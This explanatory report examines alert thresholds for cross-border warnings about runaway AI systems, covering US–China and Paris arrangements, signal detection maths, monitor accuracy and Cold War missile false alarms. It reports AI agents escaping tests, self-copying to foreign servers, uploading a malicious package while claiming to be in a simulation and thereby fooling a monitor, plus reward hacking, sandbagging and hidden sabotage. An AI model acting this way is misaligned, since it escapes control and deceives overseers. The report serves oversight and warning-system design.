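# False alarms and alert thresholds in cross-border warnings about runaway AI systems

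## What is a cross-border warning about a runaway AI system, and does a channel for one exist?

A cross-border warning is a message from one government to another, or to an international body, that a dangerous incident has happened or may be under way. Governments have exchanged such warnings for decades about missile launches, reactor accidents and disease outbreaks. In 2026 several governments began to plan for warnings about AI, including warnings about runaway AI systems, which act outside their operators' control in a way the operators cannot promptly stop. Many officials and researchers call this loss of control. The United States and China agreed in September to open a direct line for AI incidents, and in November a group of governments and AI companies endorsed shared alerts at a meeting in Paris. By early December nobody had published the rules that either arrangement would need,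 such as what kind of event calls for a warning or what the receiving government should do with one.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent finds a password in a file, rents server space in another country, copies itself there and keeps working after the company shuts down the original. The copy is a runaway AI system because the company cannot promptly stop it. The company's government (the sender) then telephones the government of the country where the servers are (the receiver), and that call is the cross-border warning. If the engineers had noticed the first login and cut the connection within a minute, this would have been a near miss, an event that does little or no harm but could have done much.

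A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist, as when a government calls about odd traffic that came from an employee's backup script. A miss is a real danger about which no warning came in time, as when a company investigates an escaped copy of its model for three weeks before telling anyone, and the intended recipient of the warning learns of it from the victims. An alert threshold is the strength of evidence or the severity of an event at which a government must send a warning or begin a response. For example, a government might have to send a warning once a company has been unable to account for a copy of its model for six hours. If that period were cut to one hour, governments would hear of more real escapes early, but they would also receive more false alarms.

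Real events are harder to classify. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the case as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking. The agent was plainly somewhere it should not have been, but whether it was a runaway system in the sense used here depends on how fast OpenAI could have stopped it. A government deciding whether to warn anyone would have needed to know that within hours.

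### Why another government would need to know

Most software failures are a matter for the company that wrote the software, but a runaway AI system can affect another state in several ways that call for quite different messages.

The simplest case is a copy of the model on a foreign server. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it. The developer can shut the model down only on machines it controls. The companies that signed the Paris declaration in November acknowledged this limit. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promised mechanisms to "shut down model operations within their control". That promise doesn't cover a copy in a rented data centre abroad, and only the authorities there can compel the data centre to shut it down.

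An agent can also do damage abroad without moving there, if it can reach a foreign network. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a scenario in which AI agents break into the systems that run another country's critical infrastructure, partly because of lax safety measures at a laboratory. She also notes a stream of reports since July 2026 of security breaches by the most advanced models, some of which came to light only months later. For anyone abroad whose systems were at risk in the meantime, a warning delayed by months is effectively a missed one.

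Sometimes a model's flaw has reached other countries before any harm has. Developers sell the same model in many countries, and some release their models for anyone to download. If a model in one country is found to evade its monitors under certain conditions, operators elsewhere are running a model with the same flaw. A warning in that case is like a product recall notice. The sender can wait a day for better evidence, but can't wait that long if a copy of the model is spreading.

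An AI failure can also look like an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), published a week before the September summit, reports on proposals from experts in both countries. They considered cases in which an AI system disrupts the network that carries a state's nuclear orders or mounts a military cyber operation, and Washington or Beijing could have minutes to decide whether the other government was behind it. Tsinghua CISS likewise argues that deep mistrust between the major powers makes AI-enabled cyber incidents easy to misread as deliberate escalation. Al-Sayed adds a reason to take the nuclear risk seriously: the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, which may include cyberattacks.

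The sender wants very different responses from the receiver in these cases. If a copy of the system is on foreign servers, the sender wants fast action. If a failure looks like an attack, the sender wants the receiver to hold back, and the message is in effect "this came from our side, nobody ordered it, and we are trying to stop it". A false alarm about a copy leads to a needless search of a data centre, but a false assurance that an intrusion was an accident could leave the receiver too little time to defend itself. A single threshold for "AI incidents" would have to cover both cases.

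### The line between Washington and Beijing

The idea of a dedicated line predates the agreement. In June 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued that working to prevent accidents with advanced AI was not enough. The full article, in Lawfare, proposed a hotline for civilian and military AI systems or, failing that, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the two countries' existing hotlines. The proposal was modeled on the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomatic messages were.

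*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by the Substack author logogram, finds that the existing lines, the fallback option, are poorly suited to warnings about AI incidents. The officials who answer them lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. One of them, the defence ministries' telephone link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for an agent that copies itself in minutes. Calls also tend to go unanswered when relations are bad, as happened on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A new line would fix the first two problems, but it is less clear that it would fix the third.

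Little came of any of this for two years because the US and Chinese governments were not talking about AI safety. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, their last dialogue had been in May 2024, and they did not agree to start another until President Trump met President Xi Jinping in China in May 2026. The first round took place that September at a trade meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as placing it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

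That same month Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, urged the two sides to set up regular meetings rather than a hotline. Their precedent was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues have lasted when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The argument for starting with meetings is that people who have met every few months are more likely to believe each other on the telephone. But incidents were already happening, which is a reason not to delay a hotline until the meetings are established.

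Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and their governments announced both a dialogue and a communication channel. Each side published the outcome separately, the US in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China through its State Council, the central government's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both, which differ in two places. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", while the State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange of views "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026". Xinhua, the state news agency, used a third wording, "AI-related incidents", in *China, U.S. agree to establish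 AI dialogue* (2026).

The most likely explanation is branding. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI as a whole, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use it. However, the Chinese texts do not use the term, and outside the White House it normally means an AI system far more capable than any human. A coding agent that breaks into a hospital network is clearly an AI incident, but an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that it is not an SI incident. Xinhua's phrase is broader, since a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a virus has caused an AI-related incident even though no system escaped anyone's control.

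Neither government's announcement obliges anyone to send anything or limits the channel to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct one for alerting each other to serious incidents. After the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported that the two governments were still planning to set up the channel.

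A later report, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, gives his view that each government should be "able to send prompt warnings" when something goes seriously wrong with "its models". "Able to" lets a government send a warning but doesn't require it to. "Its models" makes the developer's home state the sender, which leaves out a government that finds someone else's model out of control on its own territory. The phrase also leaves unclear whose model it is when an American firm downloads a Chinese one, alters it and loses control of it.

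It is unclear what came of the promised November exchange. Bessent had said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and said that, by Trump's account, the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, but these are requests, not agreed terms. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the disputes over AI chips and export controls no closer to resolution. Neither government appears to have published an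 account of a separate session on AI or of any decision about the channel. As of early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to build a channel but were not publicly known to have built one, though they may be further along in private.

### What nobody has published

Berkowitz noticed the main gap on the day of the announcement, when it was unclear what kinds of incident would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes could still find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

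A channel would be hard to staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many American bodies with some claim on advanced AI, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, the Treasury and the State Department. None is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy with China on reducing risks. Responsibility in China is similarly divided among bodies that include regulators, several ministries and the army. So far the talks have run through the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry, which know each other from tariff negotiations. Those contacts are useful for arranging a channel, but it is not obvious that either body could tell at short notice whether a report of an escaped model was true.

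A harder problem than staffing is that a government can only pass on what it knows, and the companies know first. This is Al-Sayed's main objection to copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the round-the-clock message offices that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987. Those offices carry notices about the governments' own weapons, so the sender is describing its own actions. But private companies hold the most advanced AI, American rules mostly encourage them to share their models with the government voluntarily, and some of the recent hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported themselves. Even a perfectly staffed American office could have nothing to report during the first week of an incident. Al-Sayed does see one merit in the centers' short standard messages, which would force both governments to settle technical and procedural questions that they have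 so far been able to avoid.

The two states also lack shared definitions and procedures for AI incidents, which logogram points out are a new kind of threat. This makes silence hard to interpret. If Beijing knew that Washington had to report any escaped copy of a model within a day, a day without a report would be mildly reassuring. Without knowing what Washington counts as an incident, Beijing can't tell whether nothing happened or an American official decided that an event didn't qualify. Warnings are hard to interpret too, because a receiver who doesn't know how much evidence lies behind a call has to guess whether it reflects the sender's routine caution or a real emergency.

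Governments at both ends of a warning line need to share criteria for when to issue a warning, even if they don't publish them, and nothing public shows that they do share them. They may have reasons not to publish criteria. Two governments that have only just resumed talking may manage to agree on a telephone line because they left out the contentious definitions, and a line with no rules is still quicker than going through an ambassador. Governments might also prefer to keep their thresholds secret, for fear that publishing them would show rivals how much they can detect.

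### The Paris Call

The other arrangement of 2026 has more members and softer language. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, many of whom joined by video. His office, the Élysée, released the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same text as the Paris Declaration.

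The signatories say that they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alert systems essential. However, they do not make this a duty. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text contains no deadline, contact point or threshold.

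It does improve on the US–China announcements in two respects. The signatories want information to flow among companies and between companies and governments, as well as between states, which addresses Al-Sayed's worry about who knows first. They also include "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. Warnings about precursors would arrive earlier and leave more time to act, but more of them would be false alarms.

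Accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. More importantly, the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

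The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, Stanciuc reported, and on alerts the complaint is fair, because a signatory that kept quiet about an escaped model would break no specific promise. The text's main merit is that the companies' signatures may matter more than the governments', since OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first to know if one of their own models escaped.

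Whoever writes the missing rules will have no past AI warnings to learn from. But governments have spent decades deciding when to warn about missiles, reactors, epidemics and failing banks, and have left a long record of false alarms and warnings that came too late.

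## How is an alert threshold calculated when false alarms and misses both cost something?

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise, provides a way to calculate an alert threshold. The inputs are the quality of the evidence, the costs of a false alarm and of a miss, and the base rate, which is the share of monitored events that are real dangers. For runaway AI systems, researchers have rough figures on the quality of the evidence and very little on costs or base rates. The calculation is still worth doing because some of its results hold even when the inputs are badly wrong.

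### Overlapping evidence

Suppose a company watches how much data its AI agents send out of a test environment. A large transfer is a warning sign because an agent that copies itself abroad has to send a very large file. But backup scripts also send large files, and a careful agent could send its copy in small pieces over a week, so the transfer sizes of harmless events and real escapes would overlap. Wherever the company set its alert threshold, some backups would trigger false alarms and some escapes would be missed.

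*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the same problem using eye pressure, which doctors use as a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A lower cut-off finds more glaucoma but gives more healthy people a false alarm. Moving the cut-off can't reduce both errors at once. Only better evidence can, because it makes the results for healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

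In their breast cancer screening example, doctors who order further tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might find 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women. Because healthy women greatly outnumber women with cancer, finding those 15 extra cancers causes a great many more false alarms.

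The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve measures the quality of the test, from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect test. It equals the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen real case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common real cases are.

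For AI misbehaviour, the area under the ROC curve varies widely. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reported that its best AI monitors reached 0.96 at spotting reward hacking, where an agent games its score instead of doing the task, and 0.91 at spotting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Hidden sabotage is much harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with AI assistance scored 0.588 across 22 transcripts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.743. If the suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.743 means that a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts catches only about 8% of the sabotage. A runaway system that tries to hide would probably be closer to this case than to METR's.

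### The cost formula

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given all the evidence so far. Let C_FA be the cost of acting when there is no danger, compared with doing nothing, and let C_miss be the cost of doing nothing when the danger is real, compared with acting. Because C_miss is a comparison, it is close to zero when the receiver of a warning could not have stopped an escaped model anyway, however much harm the escape does.

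Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, since it is a mistake only if the danger is absent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The sensible choice is whichever has the lower expected cost, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives as the general rule for decisions of this kind. So a government should act when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

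p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

A government rarely knows p directly. What it can hope to know is the likelihood ratio, L, which is how probable the evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how probable it would be if the event were harmless. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by L. If b is the base rate, the odds beforehand are b / (1 − b), and the rule becomes:

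L > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. They also note that L at the cut-off equals the slope of the ROC curve there, so the formula identifies the best operating point on the curve. When dangerous events are rare, the required L is very high. If one event in 10,000 is dangerous and the two errors are equally harmful, the evidence must be at least 9,999 times as probable under danger as under innocence to justify acting.

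### One real event in 10,000

Suppose the AI companies in one country flag 10,000 events a year for review, and one of them is a real escape. The number of flags is invented but plausible, since Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An automated log monitor then checks the records of each flagged event and raises an alarm for 95% of real escapes and 1% of harmless events. That would be an excellent test, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.97.

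The log monitor raises about 100 false alarms a year (1% of 9,999) and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.9%.

People who hear "95% accurate" tend to expect closer to 95% of alarms to be true, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The 95% is the probability of an alarm given an escape, but an official deciding whether to send a warning needs the probability of an escape given an alarm. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for systems that detect computer break-ins and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits their performance. For example, if the log monitor caught every escape, an alarm would still be true only 1% of the time. If it instead raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless events rather than 1%, an alarm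 would be true nearly 9% of the time.

Swets and colleagues cite a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. Because bombs are so rare, the detector would have raised an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so the share of alarms that are true on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in real use. It also notes that a monitor can have a minimum false-alarm rate that changing the cut-off won't reduce. For example, if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless events, any cut-off that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

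Checking the harmless cases is also difficult. METR presumed 8,229 runs harmless without reviewing them by hand, and it expects that about 6% of them are mislabeled. This error rate is tolerable for comparing monitors, but it is too high to confirm that a monitor wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand.

### What a second check adds

Now suppose the company that rents out the servers checks each alarm against its own traffic records. Assume this traffic check is as good as the log monitor and independent of it, meaning that a harmless event that triggers the log monitor is no more likely than any other to trigger the traffic check. The traffic check would then confirm only about one of the 100 false alarms, while both checks would detect the real escape 90% of the time. An alarm that both checks support is therefore true about 47% of the time, up from 0.9%. A third independent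 check of the same quality would raise this to about 99%. But requiring even two checks to agree raises the chance of missing the escape from 5% to nearly 10%.

All of this depends on the two checks making errors independently. If the traffic check repeats every error of the log monitor, perhaps because both rely on the agent's own account of what it did, it confirms all 100 false alarms, and the probability that an alarm is true stays at 0.9%. If one in ten of the log monitor's false alarms also triggers the traffic check, a confirmed alarm is true about 8% of the time. Swets and colleagues warn more generally that counting the same information twice doubles its weight and distorts the estimate. Missile-warning crews want confirmation from two different kinds of sensor for the same reason.

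Independent checks are harder to get with AI systems, because the systems produce persuasive explanations of their own behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic's staff had similarly reported in July that its models attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were simulated. The company later said it should not have relied solely on what the model said it believed. A monitor and a human who both read the model's reasoning are not two independent checks. PyPI's upload records would be much closer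 to an independent check, because they don't depend on what the model thought or wrote.

Even after a proper second test confirms an alarm, the alarm may still be more likely false than true. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening among a company's employees, of whom about 0.3% were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and a more expensive confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

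### A threshold belongs to an action

Whether 0.9% or 47% is high enough to act on depends on what the government plans to do. The threshold can vary widely, as three responses to a possible escape across a border show.

The least disruptive response is to notify the other government's duty officer of an unconfirmed alarm and ask them to preserve the logs of specific servers for a week. A false alarm takes both sides a few hours of work. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the formula gives a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alarm from the log monitor alone has a 0.9% chance of being real, which is well above that threshold. Sending these notices is therefore the right policy, even though more than 99 in 100 will be wrong.

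At the other extreme, the receiving government could disconnect a whole data centre that also serves hospitals and payment systems, so a false alarm would do serious harm. If a miss does only twice as much harm, the threshold is about 33%. The log monitor's alarm alone falls far below that. An alarm confirmed by the independent traffic check has a 47% chance of being real, which is above the threshold, although the government would still be wrong slightly more often than right when acting on such alarms.

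A search of the suspect servers falls somewhere in between. If missing an escape is 50 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is about 2%, so the search should wait for the traffic check.

A channel with a single alert threshold would therefore get at least two of these responses wrong. A 33% threshold would suppress almost every useful early notice, while a 0.1% threshold would lead governments to disconnect data centres because of one monitor's alert. When the possible actions are graded, Swets and colleagues set two or three thresholds on the same probability scale. AI companies already do something similar. OpenAI has a monitor that can pause an agent's long-running session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. A pause does little harm and is easy to undo, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. Central banks face the same choice when they use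 loss functions to weigh missed financial crises against false alarms.

HIV testing shows how a threshold chosen for one action can end up being used for another. According to Swets and colleagues, the makers of several tests chose their cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same tests and cut-offs to diagnose people. The base rate also changed, from about 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, that difference alone would move the best threshold, measured as a likelihood ratio, from about 3,000 to about 1. Two governments could easily repeat the mistake by agreeing on a low threshold for a phone call and later attaching an automatic shutdown to it.

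### When the base rate is a guess

The figure of one escape per 10,000 flagged events was an assumption, and the public record doesn't contain the data needed to replace it with a measurement. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. The reports didn't include the number of attempts before the successful one or the number that safeguards had blocked. Because such reports are written after something went wrong, they describe the attempt that worked and can't be used to estimate how often attempts occur.

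Companies' own monitoring gives some idea of the base rate. In 2026 IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real session reached the highest level. That is reassuring, but ten million sessions without an event are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 3 in 10 million. The upper limit would be higher if the monitor missed some events.

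Anthropic searched even more widely after its incidents. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents the company already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. Seven in 9.2 million is roughly one in 1.3 million, more than a hundred times rarer than in the worked example. The incidents were unauthorised break-ins during tests, not necessarily runaway systems, so the rate for runaway systems could be lower still. But Anthropic had deliberately made the initial scan very broad, and many harmless transcripts contain a web address. The base rate among flagged events depends as much on how selective the flagging is as on how AI systems behave, so two companies with identical models could report very different base rates.

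The table shows what happens if the assumed base rate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The tests, costs and thresholds stay the same. The thresholds are 0.1% for a notice, 2% for a search and 33% for disconnecting a data centre.

| Real escapes among flagged events | Probability after the log monitor's alarm | Justified response | Probability after both independent checks | Justified response |
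|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Notice and search | 90% | Notice, search and disconnection |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | Notice | 47% | Notice, search and disconnection |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | None, narrowly | 8% | Notice and search |

The decision to search depends least on the base rate, because a search is justified in every row once both checks agree. Sending a notice on a single alarm is right in two rows and narrowly wrong in the other. The decision to disconnect a data centre depends much more on the base rate, since the same two alarms imply a 90% chance of real danger in one row and 8% in another. A government that doesn't know its base rate to within a factor of ten can still set a sensible policy on notices and searches, but for drastic action it needs more independent evidence than the middle row suggests.

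It would take a long time to learn from experience whether the guess was right. The log monitor raises about 100 false alarms a year in all three rows, so the number of alarms is almost no help in estimating the base rate. A year without a real escape would be very surprising in the top row, where there are normally ten a year, but it would happen about 37% of the time in the middle row and 90% of the time in the bottom one. Real events may also be unevenly spread over time. Bouke found that seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents communicating through channels nobody had intended to give them. The yearly average is probably a poor guide to an alarm raised the day after an agent has escaped.

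### Waiting has a price

The formula covers a choice between acting and not acting, but officials can often wait for better evidence instead. In the worked example, if a false notice counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 1,000, sending a notice on every alarm from the log monitor causes about 150 units of harm a year: 100 from false alarms and 50 from the 5% chance of missing the one real escape. Waiting for the traffic check to confirm each alarm causes about 98 units, nearly all from the higher chance of a miss. Waiting therefore causes less harm overall if the delay itself adds less than about 57 units when the escape is real, or roughly 6% of the harm from a miss.

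A day's delay may well pass that test for a flaw nobody has exploited yet, but it is unlikely to pass for an agent copying itself from server to server. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. For AI warnings, the waiting time would have to depend on how fast the suspected system can spread.

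So far, though, the long delays have come from late detection and disclosure rather than from an extra day of checking. In one case in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, because an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant set. An alert threshold has no effect until someone looks at the evidence.

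### Costs that nobody can agree on

The harm from a miss is harder to estimate when the worst case is more severe. Suppose someone argues that a runaway system could cause a catastrophe a million times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold then falls to 0.0001%, which is below the 0.01% probability that an untested flagged event is real. By this calculation, the government should forward all 10,000 flagged events to its neighbour without using the log monitor. That result is clearly wrong, most likely because the calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. The ten-thousandth notice of the year does far more harm than the first if it keeps the receiver from noticing the real one.

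A threshold can also be set by fixing the number of false alarms, which avoids having to estimate the harm of a catastrophe. Swets and colleagues describe this as catching as many real cases as possible at a false-alarm rate that the decision-maker can tolerate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* mentions AI safety experiments in which a monitor may send only 2% of an agent's runs to expensive human reviewers. Two governments could likewise agree that their duty officers can handle, say, 100 notices a year, and send the 100 most suspicious. This is practical, but choosing 100 still requires a judgement about how harmful misses are compared with false alarms.

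Swets and colleagues argue that the judgement is unavoidable, because any threshold implies some view of harms and benefits. Running the formula backwards from a threshold shows how it weighs false alarms against misses. An official who won't warn a neighbour until she is 90% sure is treating a false alarm as nine times worse than a miss. She might defend that ratio for disconnecting a data centre, but hardly for making a phone call. Swets and colleagues concede that stating such trade-offs openly invites criticism. They note that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital may detain to avoid releasing one violent patient.

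Decision-makers choose very different thresholds when left to themselves. In a survey that Swets and colleagues cite, a quarter of AIDS testing centre directors would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it reached 95%. When US Air Force technicians at 17 bases inspected the same metal specimens for cracks, some judged almost none of them cracked and others almost all.

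The sender and receiver of a cross-border warning are harmed by different errors. A false alarm embarrasses the sender and may expose a company's secrets, while much of the harm from a miss falls on the receiver. Suppose the sender counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, and the receiver counts it as 1,000 times as bad. The sender's threshold is then about 17% and the receiver's about 0.1%. The sender would withhold an alarm with a 5% chance of being true, although that is far above the receiver's threshold. Using the receiver's weighting to set the threshold for low-burden notices would close much of this gap. Sending the evidence and a rough probability with the alarm would also help, because the receiver could then apply its own threshold to each possible response.

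## What stopped the Cold War's false missile alarms?

People stopped the false alarms mostly by checking whether satellites and radars had detected the attack that a computer was reporting. In the cases that have become public, officers usually found the contradiction within minutes, and nobody launched a nuclear weapon. The fullest records come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. American commanders set a very low threshold for precautions that were easy to reverse and a far higher one for retaliation, broadly in line with the cost formula. Researchers still disagree about whether avoiding a nuclear launch also required luck.

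### From a rocket's flame to the President

Around 1980, the American warning system used both satellites and ground radars to detect missiles. Infrared satellites picked up the heat of a missile's flame shortly after launch and compared it with the flames of earlier Soviet missiles. Some minutes later, the missile came within range of ground radars, which detected it by bouncing radio waves off it. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), treats this cross-check between two physical phenomena as a critical feature of the design. A fire or a glint of sunlight can look like a rocket's flame to a satellite, but it gives the radars no solid object to detect on a missile's path across the Arctic.

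NORAD judged whether an attack was under way. Three other command posts would have helped organise the response: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles sent their data to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers passed the processed results to the other three.

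A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive history built on declassified documents, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the older Arctic radars about 15, while a 1960s system gave three to seven minutes' warning of launches from submarines off the coast. The President had to decide how to respond within the same period, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, allowed three to seven minutes for that decision. A launch from a nearby submarine might therefore leave no time to check whether the warning was real.

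In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer said the rule was to take no significant action on a satellite detection until another source had verified it, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence. Without that exception, an enemy could have prevented verification by destroying the radars first.

### Seven conferences a day

When a signal was ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a missile display conference, a call in which they compared their data. NORAD's commander ended it by judging whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought there might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. The highest level was the missile attack conference, which would include the President.

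Hart and Goldwater give the number of conferences at each level over 18 months:

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were 3,850 display conferences in 18 months, or about seven a day. Officers found a possible threat to North America in 147 of them, roughly one every four days, and called four threat assessment conferences. Since there was no attack in that period, the figures are good evidence that the officers could dismiss false alarms, but we can't tell from them how often the officers would have dismissed a warning of a real attack.

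Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects that sensors had detected. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook part of a rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launch. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 a Soviet crew fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

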